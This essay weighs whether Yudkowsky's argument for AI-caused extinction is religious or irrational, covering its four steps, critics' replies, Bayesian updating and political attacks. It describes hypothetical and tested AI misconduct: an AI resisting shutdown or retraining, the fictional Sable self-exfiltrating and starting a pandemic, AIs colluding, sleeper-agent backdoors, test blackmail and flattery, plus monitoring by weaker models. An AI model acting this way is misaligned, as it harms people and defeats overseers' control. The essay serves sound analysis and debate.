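# Is Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI catastrophe religious or irrational? The charges and the replies

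## What Yudkowsky argues and why it is hard to test

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for about two decades that an AI more capable than humanity would very probably kill everyone. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. By MIRI's account, its research helped found that field. Sigal Samuel writes in the Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* that Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the arrival of such an AI, but turned pessimistic after studying how little anyone knew about steering one. He still thinks alignment is possible in principle.

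Much of Yudkowsky's influence comes through the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong, the site he created in 2009, and related blogs. Its members study probability and cognitive bias to reason better, and many of them regard AI as a leading threat to human survival. Critics call his reasoning about that threat religious, unfalsifiable or lacking any numerical basis. Proponents answer that a claim can have good support before any experiment settles it.

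The fullest popular statement of his case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its thesis is that if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025) quotes this passage in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare. A superintelligence is an AI more capable than any human, and than humanity collectively, at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is not about any system that existed when they wrote, and they say little about when a superintelligence might be built. They want an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

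### The argument in four steps

The book and MIRI's *The Problem*, a long essay on the institute's website, follow the same line of reasoning.

1. AI can far exceed human ability. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at the level of the best human scientist. They point to the board game Go, where within a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Hardware gives them another reason. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and an engineer who wants ten times the computing power can often just connect ten times the chips, whereas the width of the birth canal held back the growth of the human brain. An AI that could do AI research might also improve its successors, which would then do the research better still.

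2. Training shapes behaviour without letting designers choose the resulting goals. Engineers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line. They run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well, and nobody can read those numbers as a list of aims. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "want" in a thin sense: the chess program Stockfish wants to win in that it defends its pieces and meets every obstacle with a new plan, whether or not it feels anything. They expect training for success at long tasks to produce wants of this kind, and they expect the wants to miss the designers' target. Their central support is an analogy with evolution, whose value as evidence critics dispute. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet it produced people who crave sugar, use contraception and join monasteries. A taste for sweet and fatty food was a good guide to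 nutrition until people invented junk food. Training an AI to be helpful would likewise instil tendencies that go along with helpfulness during training and come apart from it later.

3. Most such goals, pursued by a far more capable system, leave no room for humans. Matter, energy and control are useful for almost any purpose, so a superintelligence would have reason to take them whatever it was after. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or retraining it, since either would stop it from reaching its goal. None of this requires malice; MIRI's comparison is with builders who pay no attention to the crabgrass on a construction site. How to count the possible goals is a dispute of its own. As for whether the system could win, MIRI offers as a minimum picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed.

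4. A failure cannot be corrected afterwards. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares divide history at the point where an AI becomes able to kill everyone. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, and the methods must then work after it on the first try, a requirement that critics contest. The authors imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country, and who first makes him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob's good conduct there would prove little, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job.

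Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, retells one of the book's illustrations in his review on Astral Codex Ten. A company trains a chatbot, Mink, to keep users engaged. In the version the authors call a stupid toy example, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages people and makes them chat all day and show delight. With one minor complication, Mink prefers synthetic chat partners and kills the humans. With further complications, it seeks strings of nonsense text that set off its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation. The authors expect many such complications at once, so they decline to predict which goal a real system would have.

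The conclusion needs all four steps. It does not follow if AI stalls near the human level, if training does instil the intended goals, or if people can repair a bad system in time. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, argues that the conclusion also needs a premise the book hardly defends. That premise is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that simply answers questions well and has no long-term goals beyond that. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this premise. MIRI replies that solving problems over a long horizon is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. A program that completes a year-long engineering project has to notice obstacles and keep working around them, and that persistence is all that "goal" means in step two. This reply is persuasive for an AI that runs projects, but less so for one that only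 advises the people who run them.

### Which steps researchers can test now

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Yudkowsky's conclusion literally meets this standard, because he would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence by present methods and humanity was still flourishing a century later. But if he were right, nobody would survive to record the result, and nobody who takes his argument seriously wants to run the experiment in the hope of refuting it. Evidence gathered in advance therefore has to bear on the separate steps of his argument.

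Researchers can test step one by comparing programs with human experts one skill at a time. In games and protein structure prediction, the programs spent little or no time at the level of the best professionals before passing them. That record is a reason to expect the same elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about skills limited by something other than thinking. MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, since physical tests take time.

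Step two is partly testable. On another page of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that training data does not distinguish doing what is helpful from doing what makes a person say it was helpful. They think today's models have learned the second. Chatbots that flatter users, in some cases into delusion, fit this description, and Samuel notes that the flattery continued after companies had tried to train it away. MIRI also cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions, and the model did not reveal them during evaluation. This is evidence that tests can miss a hidden aim, but because the researchers planted the aim themselves, it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one. But the reviewer in The Argument points out that a chatbot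 will answer "four" to "what's 2+2?" every time, so training does produce some behaviour reliably. Nobody knows whether it can make a model care about human survival as reliably.

Researchers can test step three only on a small scale. They can stage a situation in which a model might gain by threatening someone, and The Argument's reviewer notes that models have already tried blackmail and coercion. Such tests can show that a model is disposed to take control, but not that a system with real power would succeed or that humans would die as a result.

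No experiment tests step four. Engineers could fool a model into believing it had a weapon, but a model they can fool is weaker than the one that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions about everything people could test but fails near the speed of light. The early signs of that failure were slight, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They conclude that no amount of success with weak systems would make the first strong one safe. The same gap between weak and strong systems limits what misbehaviour in today's models can prove about superintelligence.

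### Three questions the book leaves open

Kraus calls the case vivid and intriguing but "not a knockdown argument", and he names three questions on which it hangs.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the difficulty of alignment to that of engineering space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where faults show up late or spread quickly, or an adversary looks for them. Kraus replies that analogies are risky for a technology without precedent, and that AI developers, unlike natural selection, can pause the process, examine the product and make changes. He is optimistic mainly because AI systems could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans cannot tell correct proposals from wrong ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system clever enough to contribute useful ideas and well enough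 behaved not to kill people.

Three chapters of the book describe how a misaligned AI might succeed. Sable, a fictional AI, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus argues that better security could stop a real system at each barrier Sable clears. Cheap models could monitor the messages and memory of stronger ones. An AI attempting a takeover might also face billions of other capable AI agents, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with one another and exclude humans.

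Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus considers this seriously implausible. Before anyone builds such a system, visible harms could alarm the public and bring regulation, and developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The second approach fails if there is a sharp break between the last AI safe to study and the first able to kill everyone. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a break.

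These objections should lower a reader's estimate of the conclusion's probability, but not to near zero. Kraus himself ends by saying that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### Three claims and the numbers attached to them

People in this dispute often conflate three claims that can be judged separately: that it is legitimate to reason from causes and analogies to an event nobody has observed, that the risk is serious, and that death is nearly certain.

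Many people accept the first two claims and reject the third. Alexander thinks it is hard to get the probability of the full nightmare within a decade below 5 or 10 percent, and he puts his own overall figure under 25 percent. The reviewer in The Argument was uncertain, both before and after reading the book, whether anyone could shape an AI's wants well enough for humanity to survive, yet calls rushing ahead insane. A LessWrong commenter on *The Problem* would have been less critical had MIRI concluded only that AI seems extremely dangerous and survival uncertain. The same commenter thought an AI takeover would seem about a third as likely if there were three years of near-human systems before anything clearly superintelligent arrived. Showing that Yudkowsky is overconfident therefore refutes the third claim but not the second, and a 10 percent risk, however alarming, does not support a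 figure of 99.5 percent.

That figure is Yudkowsky's own. Samuel reports it in Vox, along with Soares's estimate of "above 95 percent", and Kraus traces it to a remark Yudkowsky made to the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose about Roose's chance of being killed by AI. Soares objects even to the word "risk". He told Samuel that people in a car heading for a cliff do not discuss "gravity risk". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent if governments do not respond with aggressive policies.

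People who state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, are often estimating different things. A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, recommends separating the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the chance all things considered. Someone who puts the first at 95 percent, but sees only a 50 percent chance that anyone will build superintelligence that way, gets a 47.5 percent chance of catastrophe from that route. The post also reproduces Yudkowsky's complaint that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, that most of them lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that it works socially as a sort of astrological sign. He describes his own estimates as pretty rough, so it would be a mistake to read 99.5 percent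 as the result of a calculation.

### How evidence should move a probability

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer, gives the example of a person who thinks a team has a 20 percent chance of winning and might bet at odds of 4 to 1 against it, even if the two sides have never met. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with a calculation that anyone could repeat. In 1662 John Graunt used London parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. There are no comparable records of civilisations that built superintelligence.

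Rationalists hold that such beliefs are still answerable to evidence, by way of Bayes' rule. The rule starts from a prior, the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. It then uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. In terms of odds the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

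Suppose someone gives a claim a prior probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and then makes an observation that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 9, so the probability rises to 25 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 cases, the claim is true in 10 and false in 90. If the observation occurs in 60 percent of the true cases and 20 percent of the false ones, it occurs in 6 true cases and 18 false ones. The claim is therefore true in 6 of the 24 cases where the observation occurs, which is 25 percent.

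The third claim requires a lot of evidence. A probability of 99.5 percent is odds of 199 to 1, and reaching it from odds of 1 to 9 takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,800. Seven independent observations, each with a ratio of 3, would be enough. If several of them rest on one shared assumption, however, multiplying their ratios counts that assumption more than once. The prior matters as much. With a prior of one in a thousand, the observation that took the first person to 25 percent leads to about 0.3 percent, and Bayes' rule does not determine which prior to use.

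An observation that is equally probable whether or not the argument is right has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in it. Humanity's survival of today's chatbots has a ratio of nearly 1, since Yudkowsky and his critics both expected it. For both sides, the rule also means that if misbehaviour by current models counts in favour of the argument, good behaviour in the same tests has to count against it, at least a little.

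### Why the dispute grew louder in September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In posts on X quoted by the British magazine Prospect, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called this estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September.

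Hubinger's estimate concerns the second claim. It covers ten years and allows that nobody may build a superintelligence in that time, or that somebody may align one. Because it comes from inside a leading company, it makes the worry harder to dismiss as one man's eccentricity, but it is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. The writer in Prospect remarks that neither man said anything new, and complains that commentators assumed the people who make the technology must know best. This writer objects to the framing rather than the numbers, arguing that the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the public received Stephen Hawking's earlier "prophecies" about AI as if they came from a guru.

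## The claim that it resembles a religion

Years before the current dispute, scholars of religion were comparing writing about AI with apocalypticism, the belief that the present world will soon end or be totally transformed. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) identifies three elements of its early Jewish and Christian forms: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect a transformation that will let them live there in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in popular science books on robotics and AI, chiefly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They were frustrated by the limits of bodily life and looked forward to a virtual world inhabited by intelligent machines and by people who had copied their minds into computers. These people would be immortal because their minds could be duplicated any number of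 times.

### How much of this fits Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has similar hopes. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, he wrote that his anger "burns to tear apart the way-things-are", a passage the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in an essay on the outlook behind worry about AI. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), cites Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, which include perfect health and immortality, and his remark that it is not ambitious enough to imagine less than mansions with robotic servants for everyone. As for transformed bodies, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile New Statesman profile by Gareth Watkins (2025), reports Yudkowsky's view that a digital copy of someone's brain would be that same person, so the person could live on in it.

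These are his hopes for a superintelligence that somebody has managed to align, but he forecasts that everyone will die. Jewish and Christian apocalypses often end with a judgment in which the wicked perish and the faithful enter a new world. In Yudkowsky's forecast, people who believe him die with everyone else, and no better world follows. Geraci's comparison fits Kurzweil's optimism well and Yudkowsky's wish for immortality fairly well, but it leaves out the forecast of extinction, the claim critics most want to discredit.

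Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council in the United States, compares the AI debate to millenarian belief, the expectation that a perfect age will arrive through catastrophe. Thelot describes a six-stage story that recurs in such belief and matches each stage to something in the debate. Yudkowsky's own position fits some of the stages and contradicts others.

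| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | Yudkowsky's position |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | He regards death as intolerable |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from mortal bodies | AI built with present techniques will kill them |
| Tribulation | People lose jobs and society is upended | Plays no part in his argument |
| Existential risk | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | His central claim |
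| Intervention | A technologist solves the alignment problem | Nobody is on course to solve it, so governments must stop the research |
| Utopia | An aligned superintelligence brings abundance and digital life | Possible in principle, but the catastrophe would rule it out |

Thelot completes the sequence by combining the optimists' hopes with the pessimists' fears. In both the Christian story and the AI story, according to Thelot, the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise to arrive. Yudkowsky, however, thinks governments can and should prevent the AI catastrophe.

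The template also fits accurate warnings. Thelot mentions scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid as a secular example of the fifth stage. An astronomer who had found a real asteroid on course for Earth would match most of the template by issuing a warning, urging people to prepare and looking for a technical rescue.

### Prophets without a god

In *Prophetic memory*, the media scholar Lagerkvist, the biblical scholar Scheuer and the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2026) compare how people talk about AI with the conduct of the prophets in the Hebrew Bible. They use "prophetic memory" to mean a set of shared patterns, inherited from the biblical traditions, that speakers follow without intending to or noticing. A prophet appears in a time of crisis, claims to see what is coming, speaks of both doom and rescue, and tells the community what to do. Their modern examples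 include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yudkowsky.

This describes Yudkowsky better than Geraci's scheme does. A biblical prophet's warning of doom also gave people hope, because it meant they might still avert the disaster. Yudkowsky likewise says that everyone will die and proposes a treaty to prevent it.

The evidence for the pattern is less convincing than the idea itself. The paper gathered material partly by searching for articles that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", so it was bound to find apocalyptic language. In the Guardian interview it quotes, Yudkowsky says that humanity's remaining time looks "more like five years than 50 years", but the comparisons with *Terminator* and *The Matrix* are the journalist's. The paper also treats Altman's guess that language models would soon challenge Google's search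 engine as prophetic speech. It concedes that such a remark sounds commonplace, but argues that what matters is who makes it. Harari denies being a prophet, and the paper points out that the prophet Amos did too. If speakers fit the pattern whether they claim to be prophets or deny it, we learn little about them from the fact that they fit.

Lagerkvist and colleagues also suggest a motive for predicting catastrophe. They argue that the AI industry builds its power on prophecy, and that stories of catastrophe seem to attract investment rather than deter it. This is somewhat plausible in the case of Altman, who signed a statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023 while his company was racing to build the technology. It fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he wants governments to shut the research down. Lagerkvist and colleagues do not conclude that the predictions are false. They note that one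 biblical mark of a false prophet was a prediction that failed to come true, and they leave the AI predictions to be judged the same way.

Their account treats apocalyptic thinking as a biblical inheritance. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) argues that scientific apocalyptic thinking need not come from the Bible. The ancient Stoics, whose views on comets Seneca set out in his *Natural Questions*, held that the solar system was unstable and that worlds repeatedly end in catastrophe. After Newton published the *Principia*, the stability of the solar system became one of the first open questions in the new physics, and it was reasonable to fear that planets might collide. Work on the question drove much of the eighteenth century's progress in mathematics and astronomy, and showed that the system was more stable than people had hoped. The builders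 of nuclear weapons later had their own apocalyptic outlook, based on what they knew the weapons could do.

Schliesser admits that his sample is small and that many elements of present-day alarm about climate and AI are plainly Christian in origin. His cases still show that people can arrive at the idea of a world-ending catastrophe through physics or engineering, without drawing on the Book of Revelation. They do not show that such ideas tend to be true, and the eighteenth-century fear was mistaken. Calculation could settle that question, but he thinks no facts that anyone is likely to discover could dissipate the dread about AI, partly because people cannot follow what these systems do quickly enough to catch a threat in time. Critics who call Yudkowsky's belief unfalsifiable can cite that admission, though Schliesser himself takes the danger seriously and thinks it very likely that AI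 systems will soon build their successors.

### Salvation by technology

One version of the charge is based on the history of the ideas. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), which Farrell reviewed for Lawfare, traces them to science fiction and analytic philosophy. In the 1990s the novelist Vernor Vinge described a "Singularity", a point at which machines more intelligent than people begin to improve themselves and ordinary human history ends. Kurzweil expected it to be delightful, while Yudkowsky came to fear it. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious vision, not a scientific one. Becker calls the result an "ideology of technological salvation" and summarises its programme as "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." He objects that this ignores the physical limits and political choices that people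 have to face. Farrell adds a comparison with the alchemists of Renaissance Prague, who also promised eternal life and had influence with rulers.

This fits Yudkowsky's hopes, and it identifies a weakness in how he came to his fears. He and others formed their picture of a superintelligence long before anyone had built a large language model, so it may not describe the systems that companies are now building. Finding out whether it does requires looking at those systems. Farrell wrote in June 2025 that he and most members of a leading association of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would soon produce an AI able to improve itself. That doubt, if correct, would count heavily against Yudkowsky's first step, with or without the resemblance to alchemy.

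Farrell himself gives a reason to be cautious about judging ideas by their origins. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, which helped create the capital on which modern industry depended. That capital was real whatever one thinks of the theology. Farrell suggests that a quest for eternal life may similarly have driven the creation of AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative to fund.

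The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru named this family of ideas TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are about enhancing human beings, creating new kinds of mind and spreading them through space. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermism holds that the far future should weigh heavily in moral choices. Torres calls TESCREAL a new secular religion in which people build heaven for themselves, and says it was invented by atheists who lacked the meaning and hope that traditional religion had provided.

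Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that stopping it would cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Outsiders who don't know this will find their disagreement hard to follow.

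Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Someone can accept the argument about AI risk and have no interest in living for ever or settling space. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that. If a community working for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is in favour of religion. This reply answers Torres's grouping of these beliefs, but it does less to answer a critic who says that the people who foresee a technological hell also hope for a technological paradise, and who asks whether the hope affects their judgment.

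### A refusal of comfort

Carlsmith's sympathetic account of the same psychology nearly reverses the charge. He calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism". A deep atheist denies, like any atheist, that a good God made the world, but also withdraws trust from whatever might take God's place, such as nature, parents, teachers or institutions. Yudkowsky's parents were Orthodox Jews, and he has described losing confidence in the sanity of the people around him as a trauma that a person must go through to start growing as a rationalist. He begins one of his verses with "No rescuer hath the rescuer" and goes on to say that there is "only nothingness above".

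Carlsmith reconstructs how this leads to worry about AI. If a perfect God were the source of everything, one could expect whatever exists to be good underneath. Without such a God, what exists need not be good. Most arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value, so anyone who claims that a particular one will turn out well needs evidence. An intelligent agent need not be good either. Reasoning helps an agent understand the world and get what it wants, but on this view it cannot give the agent its first want. Humans care about friendship and pleasure because evolution gave them those wants. An AI that started out wanting paperclips would have got that want from training, and growing more intelligent would give it no reason to adopt a kinder one.

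On this view, the comforting belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine will discover morality and obey it is the one that resembles faith. Carlsmith notes that some philosophers think moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants and that reason can detect them. But few of these philosophers would rely on reasoning alone to make an AI good, and many would say that a machine might know the moral truth and not care.

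Carlsmith also objects that a person who reasons well can trust things when the evidence supports it. How far to trust one's parents or one's civilisation is therefore a question of fact, and constant vigilance has drawbacks that the mere possibility of danger does not justify. He suspects that Yudkowsky sometimes finds nobody above him because he has ranked everyone else below himself. Carlsmith writes that "sometimes the rational should stay as children", meaning that people should defer when somebody else is more likely to be right.

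Watkins starts from the same grief and reaches a harsher verdict. He thinks Yudkowsky was always writing about and against death, and "was never writing about" whether AI will kill people. Following the critic Frank Kermode, he adds that apocalyptic stories let people feel they live at the end of a plot rather than in its shapeless middle. Fear of death would easily explain why Yudkowsky once believed in a machine that would abolish death, but it explains less well why he gave up that belief for a forecast in which everyone dies soon. The wish to live at a decisive moment might explain both beliefs. Watkins does not claim that either motive settles the matter, and says he cannot tell whether AI will kill us all.

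### The founder and his followers

Other critics focus on the rationalist community. It has a founder, a large body of his writing that members are expected to know, and its own vocabulary, and Watkins calls it a cult. Some criticism comes from insiders such as Michael Vassar, who used to run Yudkowsky's institute. In October 2025 he said that the market for apocalyptic warnings was growing faster than anyone's record of correct predictions. He thought that Yudkowsky's reputation exceeded his successes, and that members had stopped thinking once they became respectable.

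The incident critics cite most often is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might torture people who had known it was possible and had not helped create it, because the threat would give them a reason to help now. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. To outsiders, LessWrong looked like a sect whose leader believed in a vengeful god and forbade members to speak of it. Yudkowsky later said he had never thought the argument worked, and had objected to someone publishing an idea that would harm its readers if it did work.

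Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the basilisk is evidence that one man could close a subject on a site devoted to open inquiry, and it drew far more attention to the idea than the post would have attracted on its own. It is poor evidence about his argument that AI will kill everyone, because no step of that argument uses the basilisk. The basilisk is also supposed to give people a reason to build the machine sooner, while Yudkowsky argues that they should not build it.

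Critics also compare the community with sects that survive the failure of a prophecy. The classic study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin that expected a great flood in December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, the believers began to seek converts only after the flood failed to come, because winning others over eased the conflict between their faith and the facts. Thomas Kelly challenged this account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences* in 2025, using newly opened archives. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date, that Martin recanted and her followers soon dispersed, and that the researchers had interfered with the group, one of them by posing as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the most famous case of belief growing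 stronger after a failed prophecy did not happen as the book describes. The comparison also depends on a prophecy whose date has passed, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets no date.

Yudkowsky wrote about this danger in blog essays in 2007. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* argues that any group with a shared purpose drifts towards flattering its members and resenting its critics unless people keep working against it. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* proposes that a group may become more fanatical after a shock because the moderates leave first, so the remaining members' average belief is stronger even though nobody has changed their mind. He said that the founders of a cause should expect the problem in their own group, and he did not claim that knowing about it makes a group immune.

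An August 2025 letter by the rationalist blogger Zack Davis gives some reason to think that the community does not simply repeat its founder's views. Writing to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was working on a book about the movement, Davis listed dissenters. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects language models to stall and a different design to overtake them. Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, has written about the incentives that lead people to invent reasons to think powerful AI is near. These disagreements are mostly about timing and method, so they are better evidence that members of the community argue with one another than that they doubt the danger.

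Davis also argues that if people had wanted a substitute faith, Kurzweil should have attracted the larger following in Silicon Valley, because his books promise immortality and transcendence and fit the pattern of a religion far better than anything by Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky attracted more followers because engineers found his writing on probability and reasoning credible as a literal description of the world. This is one man's reading of his own movement, and plenty of religions have attracted people by offering arguments. Still, the comparison with religion doesn't explain why Yudkowsky's following was larger than Kurzweil's.

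### The charge in politics

By June 2023 Andreessen was attacking an AI-risk "cult". Later that year, Farrell's Economist article *The Singularity is Nigh!* described him and his opponents as rival sects. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* uses "we believe" 113 times, lists patron saints, and equates slowing AI with murder. If religious form counted against a forecast, it would count against Andreessen's forecast of abundance as much as Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction.

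In September 2026 the charge entered national politics. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a public warning, and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, responded to him and others like him in a series of interviews. Townhall (2026), a conservative site that agreed with Sankar, quotes him calling their belief "a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" whose prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality". He was criticizing effective altruism, not Yudkowsky by name, and described it as the dominant culture of the AI companies. According to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, he also wrote that the movement's followers were trying to take control of AI from ordinary Americans. President Trump separately called the warnings a hoax.

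Sankar gave his reasoning most fully on 11 October, in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He said that Americans would be right to panic if Coxon were speaking as a technically informed person, but that once they understand Coxon is offering "a theological critique", they can weigh it against what AI is actually doing. Sankar thinks the people building AI have filled a God-shaped hole with "the machine God of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He attributed to Coxon a 10 percent chance that AI ends humanity, although the published estimate of more than 10 percent came from Evan Hubinger. He cited no survey for his claim that the vast majority of about 2,000 American AI researchers share the effective altruists' worldview. He also said that many researchers have taken up smoking to show their confidence that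 AI will cure cancer. International Business Times' *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking* notes that he named nobody and offered no evidence.

Sankar has an interest in the outcome, because Palantir sells AI software to the American military, intelligence agencies and companies, and a public afraid of AI might restrict it. Trump delivered one of his dismissals to a conference through the phone of Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, whose chips Yudkowsky's treaty would put under supervision. The other side has interests too. La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA* summarises an earlier interview in which Sankar called pessimism a fundraising strategy, because a company that says its product will put everyone out of work is also telling investors how powerful the product is. That may be true of chief executives, but it does not explain why Coxon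 left Anthropic, or why two safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, left Google DeepMind at about the same time with similar warnings.

In that earlier interview Sankar also claimed that religious people are more sceptical of AI catastrophe, which would support his view that unbelievers are filling a gap. But there are prominent counterexamples. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) reports that the Vatican is publicly worried about AI, and that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, calls it the central issue of the age and says its builders are "summoning the demon". A lack of religion cannot be what alarms them, though they need not accept Yudkowsky's argument, and Bannon's language is more religious than Yudkowsky's.

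### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, and benzene does have that structure. But the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant, depending on what a person was relying on in the first place.

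Suppose a listener gives AI catastrophe a probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. She then hears that an AI researcher is alarmed, which she thinks is three times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. Later she learns that the researcher belongs to a group whose members would have been alarmed whatever the facts were. The alarm now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she returns to 5 percent. She has no reason to go lower, because a warning that would have come in any case is not evidence of safety. Her discovery also doesn't change the weight of any other evidence she has, such as the argument itself or results from tests of AI systems.

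Sankar's point is partly sound, because if he were right about the researchers, the public should give less weight to their unsupported opinions. But he has not shown that they would have been alarmed regardless of the evidence, and many of them work with the systems daily. Palantir's business is likewise a reason to give less weight to his assurance that the danger is imaginary, though his factual claims about AI should still be judged on the evidence.

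A belief's origin can also matter if it distorts how someone handles evidence. Carlsmith gives a small example. To illustrate the brutality of nature, Yudkowsky wrote that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for low population, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper and did not find that result. Its chart shows that the beetles bred for low population ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control group. Someone who expects nature to be cruel may check a finding less carefully when it shows cruelty. This mistake does not weaken the case about AI, but the same pattern in the evidence for one of the four steps would be a serious objection to that step.

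Davis rejects sorting beliefs by the literary genre they seem to belong to. He argues that if an AI can improve itself explosively, the right concepts for describing it will not particularly resemble the fears and fantasies of past religions. Critics can still fairly use the comparison when a forecast closely follows an old story in details that nobody derived from the technology, because those details may have come from the story. This is a reason to distrust vivid scenarios more than the bare claim that people might lose control of something more capable than themselves.

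Thelot goes much further, concluding from the similarities that policymakers should give the warnings less weight and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears behind them. The essay does not examine whether training instils the goals that designers intend, or whether a misaligned system could be stopped. It relies only on the resemblance, but warnings about a real danger could resemble a religion too. A critic might repair the argument by counting how often similar predictions have failed. Thelot makes a stronger case in asking who the promised paradise is for, and in pointing to facial recognition that misidentifies people with dark skin. These are reasons to attend to present harms, whatever the probability of a later catastrophe.

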